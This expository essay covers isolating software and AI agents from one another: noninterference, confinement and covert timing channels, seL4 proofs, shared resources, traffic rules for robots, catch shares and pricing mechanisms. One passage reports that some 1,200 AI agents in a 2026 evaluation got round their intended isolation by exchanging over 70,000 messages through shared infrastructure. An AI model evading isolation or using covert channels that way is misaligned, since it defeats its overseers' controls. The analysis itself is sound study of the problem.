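Goguen and Meseguer gave this idea its standard definition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users *noninterfering* with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates this as a test. Take any sequence of actions on the system, delete A's actions and run the rest. If B could notice the difference, A has interfered with B. In symbols, A does not interfere with B if

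$$\text{out}_B(\alpha) = \text{out}_B(\text{purge}_A(\alpha)) \quad \text{for every sequence } \alpha$$

where $\text{out}_B(\alpha)$ is what B observes after the sequence $\alpha$, and $\text{purge}_A(\alpha)$ is the same sequence without A's actions.

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible sequence of actions. Suppose two programs share a disk with 10 gigabytes free. On a normal day they write 3 gigabytes between them, and deleting A's writes would change nothing for B. But if A wrote 10 gigabytes, B's next save would fail, so A is not noninterfering. The test also detects the restriction that did not show up in separate accounts when A parked permanently in the corridor, because in one possible sequence A drives away and B moves into the empty cell.

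Nobody can check every sequence, but Rushby proves a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer under which checking single steps is enough. We group the system's states by whether they look alike to B. We then check that states that look alike give B the same output, that A's actions never change how the state looks to B, and that two states that look alike to B still do after the same action is taken in both. The shared disk fails because A's writes change the amount of free space, which B can discover.

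### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had already described a practical version of the difficulty. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*.

The program could write the data to a file that its owner can read, but Lampson also listed subtler leaks. The owner has to see the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount charged. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program running at the same time could detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

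Lampson pointed out that this last channel works with any nonzero effect on speed. If the receiving program reads each signal correctly 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, each signal carries at most about 0.007 bits. At 100 signals per second, the channel could still transmit a 128-bit encryption key in about three minutes.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all these leaks, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical". Even reading from a disk or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program sends through channels that could leak, including its bill and the load it puts on the system. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because enforcement could be expensive, he added that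 some customers might prefer to limit the leakage.

### Data and memory

Isolation works best for stored data. The leading example is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof about its 8,830 lines of C code. It shows that programs in separate *partitions* cannot learn each other's secrets through stored data, except where the configuration permits communication. The proof holds even if all the programs are malicious and work together.

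Each partition receives its memory when the system starts and cannot transfer access rights to another partition. A program that fills its own memory therefore takes no memory from other partitions, unlike a program that fills a shared disk, which uses up space the others need.

Work on the proof revealed channels that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears. A partition that gave up its right could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every such right where no partition can reach it, so that no partition holds the last one.

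The proof also assumes that programs keep checking devices instead of receiving interrupts from them, that devices cannot access memory directly, and that partitions cannot communicate through external devices. The last assumption would fail if two partitions each controlled a robot with a camera in the same corridor, because one robot could see what the other was doing.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels in the model. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the confidentiality proof is now also complete for 64-bit Arm processors. A later release still included security fixes, after an audit of code that the proofs do not cover.

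Most systems have no such proof, and their designers may be wrong about which channels they have closed. In a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI meant to isolate roughly 1,200 AI agents from one another, but the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation organisation METR.

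### Time and bandwidth

Programs with separate memory may still take turns on one processor. seL4 can give each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order, so that no partition can take another's turn. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a partition could exceed its slice by making a request to the kernel just before the slice ended, because the kernel might finish handling the request before switching partitions. The next partition would then start late. Their proof does not cover such timing effects.

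Programs also leave traces in the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe how one program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads reveal which entries the other program has replaced. Even if nobody is spying, the second program slightly slows the first by replacing its data.

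*Time protection* is a set of methods for preventing this. The operating system divides the larger caches between programs and clears the processor's internal state whenever it switches from one to another. It must also make every switch take equally long, because otherwise B could learn about A from the length of the delay. If clearing takes 20 to 50 microseconds, depending on what A left behind, B has to wait 50 microseconds every time.

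According to Buckley and colleagues, earlier researchers found that mainstream processors had some internal state that no available instruction could clear. Others have since added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor, using 0.4% more silicon. In *Where are we with time protection?*, Sison (2026) says the effort to verify time protection for seL4 is ongoing.

Even a finished proof of this kind would not cover a common situation, in which a cloud operator rents different cores of one machine to different customers who run their programs at the same time. Buckley and colleagues assume a single processor core and exclude delays caused by shared connections with limited bandwidth.

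Suppose two such customers have their own cores and their own memory, but share a connection to memory that carries 40 gigabytes per second. Each has a job that would use 25 gigabytes per second and finish in 60 minutes if it ran alone. When both run together, each gets 20 gigabytes per second and takes 75 minutes, although neither customer can read or change the other's data. The operator could stop each from affecting the other by permanently limiting each to 20 gigabytes per second, but then each job would take 75 minutes even when the other customer was running nothing.

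The seL4 Foundation's news page also reports that a company called Neutrality is building a cloud platform with a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. A customer worried about delays would need to know whether that proof covers bandwidth as well as data.

One way to hide delays from a program is to control its clock. Steven Lipner considered this in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Each program would see only a virtual time that depended on its own activity. This might prevent the program from noticing that its job took 75 minutes instead of 60, but Lipner doubted that it would be enough, because users have a sense of time outside the system. The customer would still wait the extra 15 minutes for the result.

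### Energy, money and human attention

Moving the programs to separate computers removes the shared processor and memory connection, but the computers may still share a power supply. If each draws 2,000 watts when busy, either can run alone on a circuit that supplies 3,680 watts, but when both are busy they trip the breaker and stop. Buckley and colleagues mention that temperature, power use and sound can also carry information between programs, but their work does not cover these physical channels.

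A shared bill can couple programs even if nobody hides data in it. If two programs share a budget of \$1,000 a month and one spends \$900, the other has \$100 left, however well the operator has isolated its computer. Giving each program its own \$500 would stop one from spending the other's money, but their owner would still have to take any increase for one from the other or from something else.

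Human attention is harder to divide. Two coding agents may work on separate computers for months and still send everything they write to the same reviewer. A large company with enough reviewers can assign one to each agent, but a volunteer project like curl cannot. Isolating the tools that write curl's security reports does not give its maintainers more time to read them.

Isolation at this level therefore depends on whether someone can divide the supply in advance and keep to the division. This is relatively easy with electricity and money, but difficult with a maintainer who has rare expertise or an emergency that needs everyone's attention.

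### Outputs that meet in the world

Suppose two delivery firms run their route planners in separate data centers, with separate power supplies, budgets and staff. At eight in the morning, each planner sends twenty vans across the same bridge. The bridge can carry twenty vans without delay but not forty, so both firms' vans get stuck. If both firms bought the same planning software, their planners are especially likely to choose the same bridge, even though neither influences the other's choice.

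A proof that the two computers do not interfere with each other would still be correct, because the traffic jam is outside the computers. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users can get information outside the system, and they did not try to model this.

If the planners use live traffic data, one firm's vans also change the input to the other firm's planner. Planner B may then send its vans through a tunnel because planner A's vans have filled the bridge. Although the engineers have closed every direct channel between the planners, information still passes between them through traffic on the road.

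An opinion piece in Social Europe compares such effects to financial instability, which even a solvent bank can contribute to. Similarly, both planners obey every rule, and testing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong.

To remove this coupling by isolation, the firms would have to keep their vans on separate roads or not send the planners' routes to any vans. The second option would stop the planners from causing traffic jams, but also from helping to deliver parcels.

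### Is some coupling unavoidable?

These examples suggest a general argument that isolation can never be complete. Agents use finite resources, such as energy and space. A useful agent must also change something for somebody, and its outputs enter a world that other agents use. So it seems that useful agents cannot avoid affecting one another.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about people in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He wrote that if the earth's surface were an unlimited plane, people could spread out so far that they would never need to have anything to do with one another. Because the earth is a sphere, they cannot keep moving apart forever. Kant held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to enter a common legal order.

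Kant's claim is weaker than the argument about agents. He needed only the *possibility* that people on a bounded surface will affect one another to raise the question of what each may do. Two hermits on opposite sides of the earth may live their whole lives without affecting each other, but neither can guarantee that this will continue, because a descendant of one may sail to the other's island.

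The argument about agents is that they will actually affect one another, which is harder to establish because a resource can be finite without being scarce. When the agents who wanted 8 and 6 units had a pool of 20, both took all they wanted and 6 units were left over. Agent 1's draw lowered agent 2's maximum from 20 to 12, but agent 2 wanted only 6, so the coupling did not change what either agent took.

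Resources may not stay abundant. If each agent's needs grew by 10% a year, together they would need more than 20 units in the fourth year. Weak links can also matter in the long run, as the slowly filling disk showed. But many tasks end too soon for either effect to matter. For example, an agent may need 8 units for an afternoon and then shut down.

Useful agents need outputs, but these can be very limited. A program that checks whether a mathematical proof is valid and answers yes or no can be valuable to the one person who reads its answer, and that person may do nothing that affects the user of another such program. A yes-or-no answer can also have large effects if the question is whether to launch a rocket, so the number of bits an agent sends does not determine how much it changes the world.

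Agents' outputs also don't all enter the same part of the world. Suppose one program sets the temperature in a greenhouse in Norway and another plans lessons for a school in Chile. Each affects something that other agents use, but that doesn't mean they affect each other. The argument moves from "every agent affects somebody" to the much stronger claim that "every agent affects every other".

The two programs are probably still connected through, say, the world price of computer chips, but the effect is far too small for either owner to notice or care about. Economists would also call it a pecuniary externality, because it works through prices.

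Small effects become a problem when there are many of them or when someone is trying to exploit them. If each of a million programs delays an emergency call by a millionth of a second, the call is delayed by a second, even though removing any one program would make no noticeable difference. A 55% chance of reading a signal correctly is harmless between two programs that ignore each other, but it can expose an encryption key if one of them is designed to leak it. Designers can therefore tolerate some effects if they are worried about accidental delays, but not if they are worried about spies.

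Separate environments are sometimes enough. Suppose two students each practise chess against a program on their own computer, and each computer has more processing power than its program needs. During a game, nothing one program does matters to the other student. The designers do not need to prove that no possible channel exists between the programs, because nobody has a secret to protect and a slight change in temperature does not affect the game.

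The argument does show that nobody can guarantee two agents will never affect each other if they run indefinitely, their needs can grow, and their outputs go to people in the same society. Like people on Kant's bounded surface, the agents may stay apart for a long time but cannot ensure it. Designers can reasonably claim isolation for a stated task, period and set of effects, but they have to check that claim again when any of these changes.

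### The price of keeping agents apart

Isolation wastes capacity. Suppose two programs, A and B, take turns on a processor in slices of 10 milliseconds. A could use all of each slice it gets, but B needs only 2 milliseconds of each of its own. If the operating system gave B's remaining 8 milliseconds to A, A's speed would depend on B, so under strict isolation the processor must leave them unused. It then does 12 milliseconds of useful work out of every 20. Without isolation, it could work for all 20, and A would get 18 milliseconds instead of 10.

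According to the Purdue slides, Lipner concluded that designers could close channels through storage and the bill with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels, such as the load on the system, seemed to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty. Newer hardware may have reduced part of this penalty, since the instruction that Buckley and colleagues describe took no longer than clearing the main data cache alone. But it does not reduce the processor time wasted when a program reserves more than it needs.

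Proofs also take a lot of work. Murray and colleagues report that proving information-flow security for seL4 took about 51 person-months and relied on an earlier proof that had taken about 25 person-years. Their partitions also cannot remove communication links once the system is running, because changing a link would carry information in both directions. This would be inconvenient for an organisation whose teams and projects change every month.

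Isolation protects agents from each other's mistakes, but its largest drawback may be that they cannot help each other. Suppose each of the two postmen has one letter for the north of town and one for the south. Each round trip is 4 kilometers, so each postman walks 8 kilometers and together they walk 16. If they swapped letters, one could deliver both in the north and the other both in the south, halving the total to 8 kilometers. Isolated postmen cannot make this swap because they never meet.

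Isolated agents also lose benefits that nobody intended. The husband who wanted to work in the garage gained when his wife took the car to a baseball game. With his own garage and car, he would never have to wait for her, but he would have to pay for both and move the car himself. Similarly, a program that discovers a faulty file cannot warn other programs that have no way to receive the warning.

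Whether isolation is worth these drawbacks depends on what harm an interaction could do. A drug pump should not run late because an entertainment program on the same machine is busy, and preventing that is well worth leaving a processor unused. Two office assistants that keep separate calendars for people on the same team gain less from isolation. It stops them from disturbing each other's work, but both may still book the only meeting room for ten o'clock.

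## What does partial separation achieve?

The owners of the two office assistants that both booked the only meeting room for ten o'clock could let one assistant book it only in the morning and the other only in the afternoon. Neither could then take a slot that the other was allowed to use, so the assistants would need neither complete isolation nor a merged calendar. But a team that needed the room outside its assistant's half of the day would have to wait, even if the room was empty.

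*Partial separation* closes or limits some channels between agents and leaves others open. Designers can do this by setting traffic rules, removing some of the agents' actions, dividing a resource into shares, or controlling what crosses a boundary.

### Traffic rules for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and if the robots settled every conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes a *social law*, a set of constraints that designers choose in advance to forbid certain actions in certain states. For example, if every robot keeps to the right, no two will meet head-on, and they don't have to exchange messages.

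Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out the idea for robots on an $n \times n$ grid. At each step a robot moves to a neighboring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Their first law makes every robot follow the same snaking loop through all the cells without stopping. The robots never collide and need no sensors. But on a 100 × 100 grid the loop is 10,000 steps long, so a robot takes 9,999 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

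Their second law assumes that robots can detect others in adjacent cells. The law requires one-way lanes that form a coarser grid over the floor. Robots enter each junction in order of arrival, and each may turn only a few times before leaving the lanes. Inside the blocks between the lanes, robots follow more detailed rules to reach their destinations. If the grid is large compared with the number of robots, a robot that would need $t$ steps on an empty floor can always arrive in about $t + 2n$, so a journey of $n$ steps takes up to about three times as long.

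Most of this delay comes from a compulsory wait inside the blocks, and robots that restart quickly can skip it. If the first step after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, a journey without the wait takes only about 1.5 times as long as it would on an empty floor.

The robots are still coupled, but the law limits how much they can delay one another, partly by forbidding them to stop except behind another stopped robot or where the law requires it. Robot A could not have parked in one of these lanes to charge. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose separate areas for work that requires a robot to stand still.

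A law counts as *useful* if an agent can get from any one of a chosen set of states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions for reaching its goals. Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method finds one quickly in every case. When few actions apply in each state, the search is fast if the number of chosen states is fixed and the plans between them are predictable and short. Dropping any one of these three conditions makes the problem hard again. A slow search may still be acceptable, since designers need to do it only once.

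Sometimes no useful law exists. In the three-cell corridor, robot B starts to the left of robot A, and neither can pass the other. If B must be able to reach the right-hand cell, no rule about who moves when will help, because A would have to be further right and there is no cell there. The owners would have to build a passing place or remove a robot.

The guarantees also assume that every robot obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if some don't. Robots that rely on a law may be more exposed to a violation than robots that plan for violations. Under the first law, the robots have no sensors, so if one broke down, the next would drive into it.

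### Closing a road

A social law of this kind is fixed while the agents act. Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, instead studies an authority that observes the agents and changes which actions they may take. The authority does not need to know how the agents make decisions, and it does not pay or fine them. Oesterle's main example is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic.

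Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one side of a city to the other every morning. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route has them in the reverse order. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. If 2,000 drivers choose each route, everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second, and crossing it takes no time. The first driver to use both narrow roads needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads and everyone needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by returning to a wide road, because that journey would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Closing the link takes an option away from every driver but saves each of them 15 minutes, or 1,000 hours in total every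 morning.

The same closure lengthens journeys when traffic is light. With 2,000 drivers, the journey takes 40 minutes if the link is open and 55 if it is closed. The two times are equal at 3,000 drivers. A permanent closure would slow journeys whenever traffic fell below that level, which supports Oesterle's case for restrictions that respond to current traffic.

Even with 4,000 drivers, letting some use the link gives a slightly lower average journey time than closing it completely. If exactly 500 drivers used the link and the others divided evenly between the two old routes, each narrow road would take 22.5 minutes. The 500 would need 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, for an average of 64.7, compared with 65 if the link were closed. But someone would have to decide which 500 drivers get the short journey, whereas closing the link treats everyone alike.

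Oesterle argues that control through rewards assumes that different agents' rewards are comparable, and that restricting actions avoids this assumption. In the city, the authority can justify closing the link at rush hour without comparing drivers, because everyone gains. But an authority considering the 500 permits has to weigh one driver's 20 minutes against another's 2.5. If its goal is social welfare, which Oesterle defines as the total utility of all agents, it still has to compare agents' rewards to choose the restriction.

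Choosing the best restrictions is also difficult. Oesterle does not expect an efficient general method for learning them, and instead develops methods for special cases. The thesis reports that these methods produced significantly higher social welfare than leaving the agents unrestricted. Restricted agents still affect one another. For example, with the link closed, each additional driver on a narrow road delays everyone else on it by 0.6 seconds.

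### Dividing the catch

A *catch share* entitles a fisherman or a group to a percentage of the total catch that regulators allow in a fishery. If regulators limit only the total catch, each boat has a reason to race for fish before the fleet reaches the limit. With shares, a boat that starts early cannot use up another boat's share. An owner who expects to keep the share for years also has a reason to protect the stock, because the same percentage of a larger catch is worth more.

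But giving each agent a share doesn't make their total use sustainable. The sustainable catch in the GovSim lake is 50 tons a month. If regulators allowed 60 and gave each of the five fishermen a fifth, the lake would be empty in the third month, even though nobody had exceeded his share.

The best-known evidence comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008). According to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever*, they analyzed data on more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. Fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003 as those under traditional management, and the longer a fishery had used shares, the better its condition.

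KUCB's *Catch shares might save fisheries* (2008) reports that only about 1% of the fisheries used catch shares. Governments also did not assign the shares at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as better monitoring or healthier stocks at the start. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *New Study Finds Catch Shares Improve Consistency, Not Health, of Fisheries* summarises a later study, which found that shares made fishing steadier and more predictable but did not necessarily improve ecological conditions. The findings may be compatible, since steadier fishing could prevent some collapses without increasing the typical stock.

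### Boats that go elsewhere

A limit in one fishery can also send boats to another. Regional councils manage fisheries in the United States, and a fisherman may work in several regions. If a limit in the north cuts 30 trips there, but 20 of them move further south, total fishing falls by only 10 trips. A regulator who looks only at the north would overestimate the reduction threefold.

Economists call this displacement *leakage*. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016), in *Spillovers in regional fisheries management*, looked for it after New England introduced a catch-share program for groundfish (species that live near the seabed). They used a *difference-in-differences* method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. After the program began, its members caught more in total in the neighboring Mid-Atlantic region. The leakage appeared in individual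 fisheries that used similar gear and whose fish were good substitutes in the market, where boats could move more easily because they didn't need new nets or new customers.

Cunningham and colleagues show theoretically that leakage can also be zero or negative. For example, a fisher with a guaranteed catch at home might have less reason to travel. In *A Policy Impact Analysis of New England Groundfish Sectors and Effort Redirection*, Cunningham (2012) had also found that the additional effort did not seem to push Mid-Atlantic fisheries close to their capacity limits, although it could reduce profits there. The New England program therefore moved some fishing pressure to neighboring fisheries, but these results do not show that it endangered the fish there.

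Leakage could also bias the worldwide comparison. If boats leave fisheries with catch shares and deplete those without them, the shares look more protective than they are. But there were about 99 fisheries without shares for every one with them, so displaced boats probably had little effect on the average for fisheries without shares.

### Two linked commons

In the examples so far, boats moved between stocks, but resources such as fish and water can also move. *Cross-scale cooperation enables sustainable use of a common-pool resource* (Ringsmuth, Lade and Schlüter, 2019) models two communities that each harvest their own pool of a renewable resource. Cooperators harvest at the level best for their community, while defectors harvest more. Cooperators ostracize defectors, but this has little effect until cooperators make up about 35% of the community.

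Two links connect the communities. The ecological link lets some of the resource flow from the fuller pool to the emptier one, and the social link lets cooperators in one community ostracize defectors in the other. Both are at most half as strong as the corresponding links within each community.

With only the ecological link, cooperation in one community can ruin cooperation in the other. Suppose everyone in the second community cooperates. Its pool stays full, some of the resource flows into the first pool, and defectors there earn more without facing any pressure from the second community's cooperators. When the ecological link was strongest and defectors put in at least about 2.9 times as much effort as cooperators, cooperation in the first community always collapsed unless everyone there cooperated from the start. If everyone in the second community defected instead, the first behaved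 much as it would have in isolation.

Sharing information about their resources before setting harvesting norms prevented this collapse, even without ostracism between the communities. Cooperation also survived when the social link was as strong as the ecological one. In that case, defection rather than cooperation disappeared in a narrow range of effort levels.

Cutting one link can therefore be worse than leaving both in place. If a planner stops two communities from interfering in each other's affairs but leaves the water flowing between them, this may remove the pressure that restrained defectors. The model is highly simplified, and the collapse occurs in only a small part of the range that Ringsmuth and colleagues examined, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Two groups of programs that share a budget but cannot observe or sanction each other might have a similar problem,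 if sanctions affect the programs at all.

### Boundaries that control exchange

Partial separation can also start from the agent instead of the resource. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses "boundary" for something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Critch argues that the usual theories of bargaining leave out such boundaries. They often assume that each party has a fixed outcome to fall back on if talks fail, but a party that can threaten the other can change that outcome. A home that others don't enter gives a person somewhere safe to go if talks fail.

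In the ten-unit pool, the boundary could protect 5 units for each agent. Without an agreement, agent 1 has a cost of 9 and agent 2 has a cost of 1. If agent 2 gives up one unit, agent 1's cost falls by 5 and agent 2's rises by 3. If costs are in dollars, both gain when agent 1 pays \$4 for the unit. Without the boundary, agent 1 could take all it wanted before any talks began. But the boundary could just as well have protected 4 units for one agent and 6 for the other, because a pool of memory has no equivalent of a cell's membrane, which exists whether or not anyone agrees where it is, to mark which units belong to whom.

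Later in the same series, Critch defines boundaries as directed *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of a system from the outside: once we know their values, the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. The directed version distinguishes between influence that enters and influence that leaves. It divides the world at time $t$ into the system's interior $V_t$, its environment $E_t$, and a boundary with two parts. The system acts through the active part, $A_t$, and perceives through the passive part, $P_t$. Inward leakage, or *infiltration*, at one step is

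$$I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\ E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, in bits. This is how much the environment tells us about the system's next interior state and action beyond what we could already predict from the system and its boundary. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding measure of outward leakage, from the interior to the environment and the passive boundary. To get one figure for each, we can average over time. If both are zero, all influence passes through the proper channels.

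For example, suppose a program stores one bit that should never change. If another program overwrites it with a random bit of its own at every step, infiltration is 1 bit per step. If the other program does this at only half the steps, chosen at random, infiltration is about 0.31 bits per step. If the other program can only send a request that the first program can refuse, infiltration is zero, because the request arrives through the passive boundary.

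An agent can lose options even when infiltration is zero. Robot B detects robot A by driving into it, so A's influence reaches B through B's sensors. If we count the corridor and B's position in it as part of the environment, B's boundary is intact, yet B still cannot reach two of the three cells. The boundary doesn't prevent this loss because it protects only what happens inside B.

Readers of the series objected that the measure depends on which histories of the world we consider likely. An unlocked door that nobody ever tries gets the same score as a locked one, because nothing comes through either. The noninterference test for isolated programs avoids this problem by considering every possible sequence of actions. Another difficulty is that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so if those variables describe places, they do not follow a robot when it moves.

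Jan Kulveit criticized Critch's claim to have found a missing concept, saying that Critch had ignored existing research on boundaries, including work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. Critch agreed about the missing references but replied that the idea had not adequately reached economics and game theory.

### Separate economies for AI agents

Economies can also be partly separated from each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox's *permeability* is how much events inside and outside it affect each other. They warn that a crisis in a permeable sandbox could spread to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading, as a precedent. But they acknowledge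 that a completely impermeable sandbox would be useless.

One proposal is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose people hold \$50 million worth of such a currency and may convert at most \$1 million a day. If the currency loses half its value in an hour, the limit prevents a rush of money into or out of other markets. But the holders are still \$25 million poorer and may spend less on everything else, so the loss can still affect those markets.

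A separate currency does not remove competition for things outside the sandbox either. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One may give way in exchange for agent currency, which it can use later for something its user cares about more. This may be better than a race to book first, but the user whose assistant gave way still can't stay there on those dates.

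*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) suggests that shocks do not always spread far, even within one economy. In its simulation, based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, 100 language-model agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. A twelvefold increase in tourist demand raised business revenue 4.62-fold, partly because more businesses traded. Wages rose by only about 3%, which could have been chance, and the agents changed the prices of 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

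This is weak evidence that sandboxes would be safe. The economy was closed, so the trial could not test whether a crisis inside it would reach human businesses. The shock stopped because the agents rarely adjusted prices or wages, which nobody had designed as a barrier. Agents that adjusted prices every second might spread the same shock much further.

### Where the pressure moves and who decides

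| Arrangement | What it limits | What stays coupled | Where pressure can move | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules | Collisions and blocked routes | Travel times | Junctions and waiting areas | Designers, in advance |
| Removal of actions | Choices that slow everyone down | Traffic on the remaining roads | Roads that stay open | An authority that observes the system |
| Catch shares | One user taking another's allowance | The stock that all users depend on | Stocks without similar limits | Regulators |
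| Boundaries and separate currencies | Influence outside the permitted channels | Space and goods outside the boundary | Points of exchange | Owners, regulators and users together |

As with the ten-unit pool, someone has to choose how to divide the shortage. For example, if regulators base catch shares on past catches, the boats that fished hardest receive the most. Equal shares would favor newcomers but might leave a large boat without enough work.

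Whoever divides a resource must also have real power to do so. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) compares an "Allocator" with a "Figurehead" in groups of six AI agents, partly to test whether economic differences arise from the roles that experimenters announce or from rights over scarce resources that an agent can actually exercise. A fishery council whose limits nobody enforces would be closer to a figurehead.

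Sometimes no single party can set the boundary around an agent economy. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the economy's permeability results from many people's choices, so changing it requires them to act together. A firm could restrict its own agents to a separate currency, but if its competitors connect theirs directly to banks and shops, a crisis could still reach the firm's customers through those competitors. The firm would also give up trade that its competitors keep, which gives it a reason to lift the restriction.

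## Can the cost be charged to the agent that causes it?

The alternative to separating agents is to leave them coupled and *internalise* the costs, by including in each agent's payoff or objective the costs it imposes on the others. Robot A could still park in the middle of the corridor, but it would have reason to do so only when its socket was worth more than the delay to robot B.

### A price per unit

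A *Pigouvian* charge, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes an agent pay for the harm that each unit it uses does to others. In the ten-unit pool, the agents wanted 8 and 6 units, and the price of 4 led them to take 6 and 4. That price was a Pigouvian charge because giving either agent slightly more would have reduced the other's benefit by 4 per unit.

But whoever sets the price has to know how much the agents need. At a price of $t$, each agent takes $t/2$ less than it wants, so their total is $14 - t$. At a price of 2, they ask for 12 units, which is 2 more than are available, and at a price of 6, they leave 2 units idle. If agent 2's need rises from 6 to 8 while the price stays at 4, they again ask for 12. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) point out in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that a Pigouvian tax requires a central authority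 that can estimate the price of the harm quite accurately and enforce payment.

Under *cap and trade*, the authority instead fixes the total and issues permits that agents can sell to each other. If it issued ten permits for the pool and gave each agent five, agent 1 would buy one from agent 2. If agent 2's need then rose to 8, total use would stay at 10 and the value of a permit would rise from 4 to 6. The authority needs to know only the safe total, which is easy to determine for memory on a server but harder for fish in a lake.

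Whether users gain from a charge also depends on where the money goes. In the crowded resource described earlier, where each unit was worth $12 - X$, two selfish users took 4 units each and earned 16 each. A charge of 3 per unit leads each to take 3 units, the best amount for the pair. Each then earns 18 but pays 9, so both are worse off than before unless the operator returns the money. A refund that always matched what each user paid would cancel the charge, but a fixed refund of 9 each would keep the incentive and leave both with 18.

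### Payments equal to the harm

An authority that lacks this knowledge could ask the agents, but they may lie. *Mechanism design* is the study of rules that work even though participants have private information and may misreport it. Ng and colleagues use a standard rule from this field, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible joint action $a$. The mechanism carries out the joint action $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

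$$p_i = \max_{b} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)$$

The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent $i$'s wishes did not count. The second is what they actually get, so the difference is the harm agent $i$ does to them.

In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, two agents stand at the entrance of a tunnel with a treasure at the far end, and the tunnel has room for only one of them. The treasure is worth 100 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. Agent 1 goes in, pays 90 and is 10 better off. Agent 2 could get in by claiming a value of 110, but it would then pay 100 for a treasure worth 90 to it. The value an agent claims affects whether it goes in, but not how much it pays if it does.

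This is harder when agents plan ahead. Suppose agent 1 subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports a value of 10, while agent 2 reports its full 90. The mechanism then sends in the wrong agent. To prevent this, Ng and colleagues define an action's value as the agent's expected future reward minus its expected future payments. They prove that if every agent's true value takes this form, each agent does best by reporting honestly when all the others do. The definition assumes that every agent fully understands the environment and the mechanism. Ng and colleagues call such assumptions extreme and survey ways for agents to learn approximate values instead.

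Even an exact payment does not compensate anyone. In another of their examples, a factory can make one unit of a perishable product in each of two periods. Three customers want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60, but the third can't arrive until the second period. The first two customers get the product and pay 60 each, because if either had been absent, the third would have gotten a unit. The third gets neither the product nor any money. The payments total 120, although the third customer lost only 60.

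The mechanism also covers only harm to agents that submit reports. A pedestrian who finds the pavement blocked by delivery robots submits no report, so the robots pay nothing for the delay. A city could report on behalf of pedestrians, but it would then have to estimate the harm, which is the problem the mechanism was supposed to solve.

### A program that learns to set prices

Another approach is to find prices by trial and error. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) simulates eight harvesters who learn how much effort to put into catching each of four resources, such as kinds of fish, and sell their catch to buyers. Another learning agent, the policymaker, sets the prices. Its reward gives equal weight to the harvesters' revenue, the buyers' utility, fairness and the state of the stocks. The researchers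 also trained policymakers that pursued only one of these goals.

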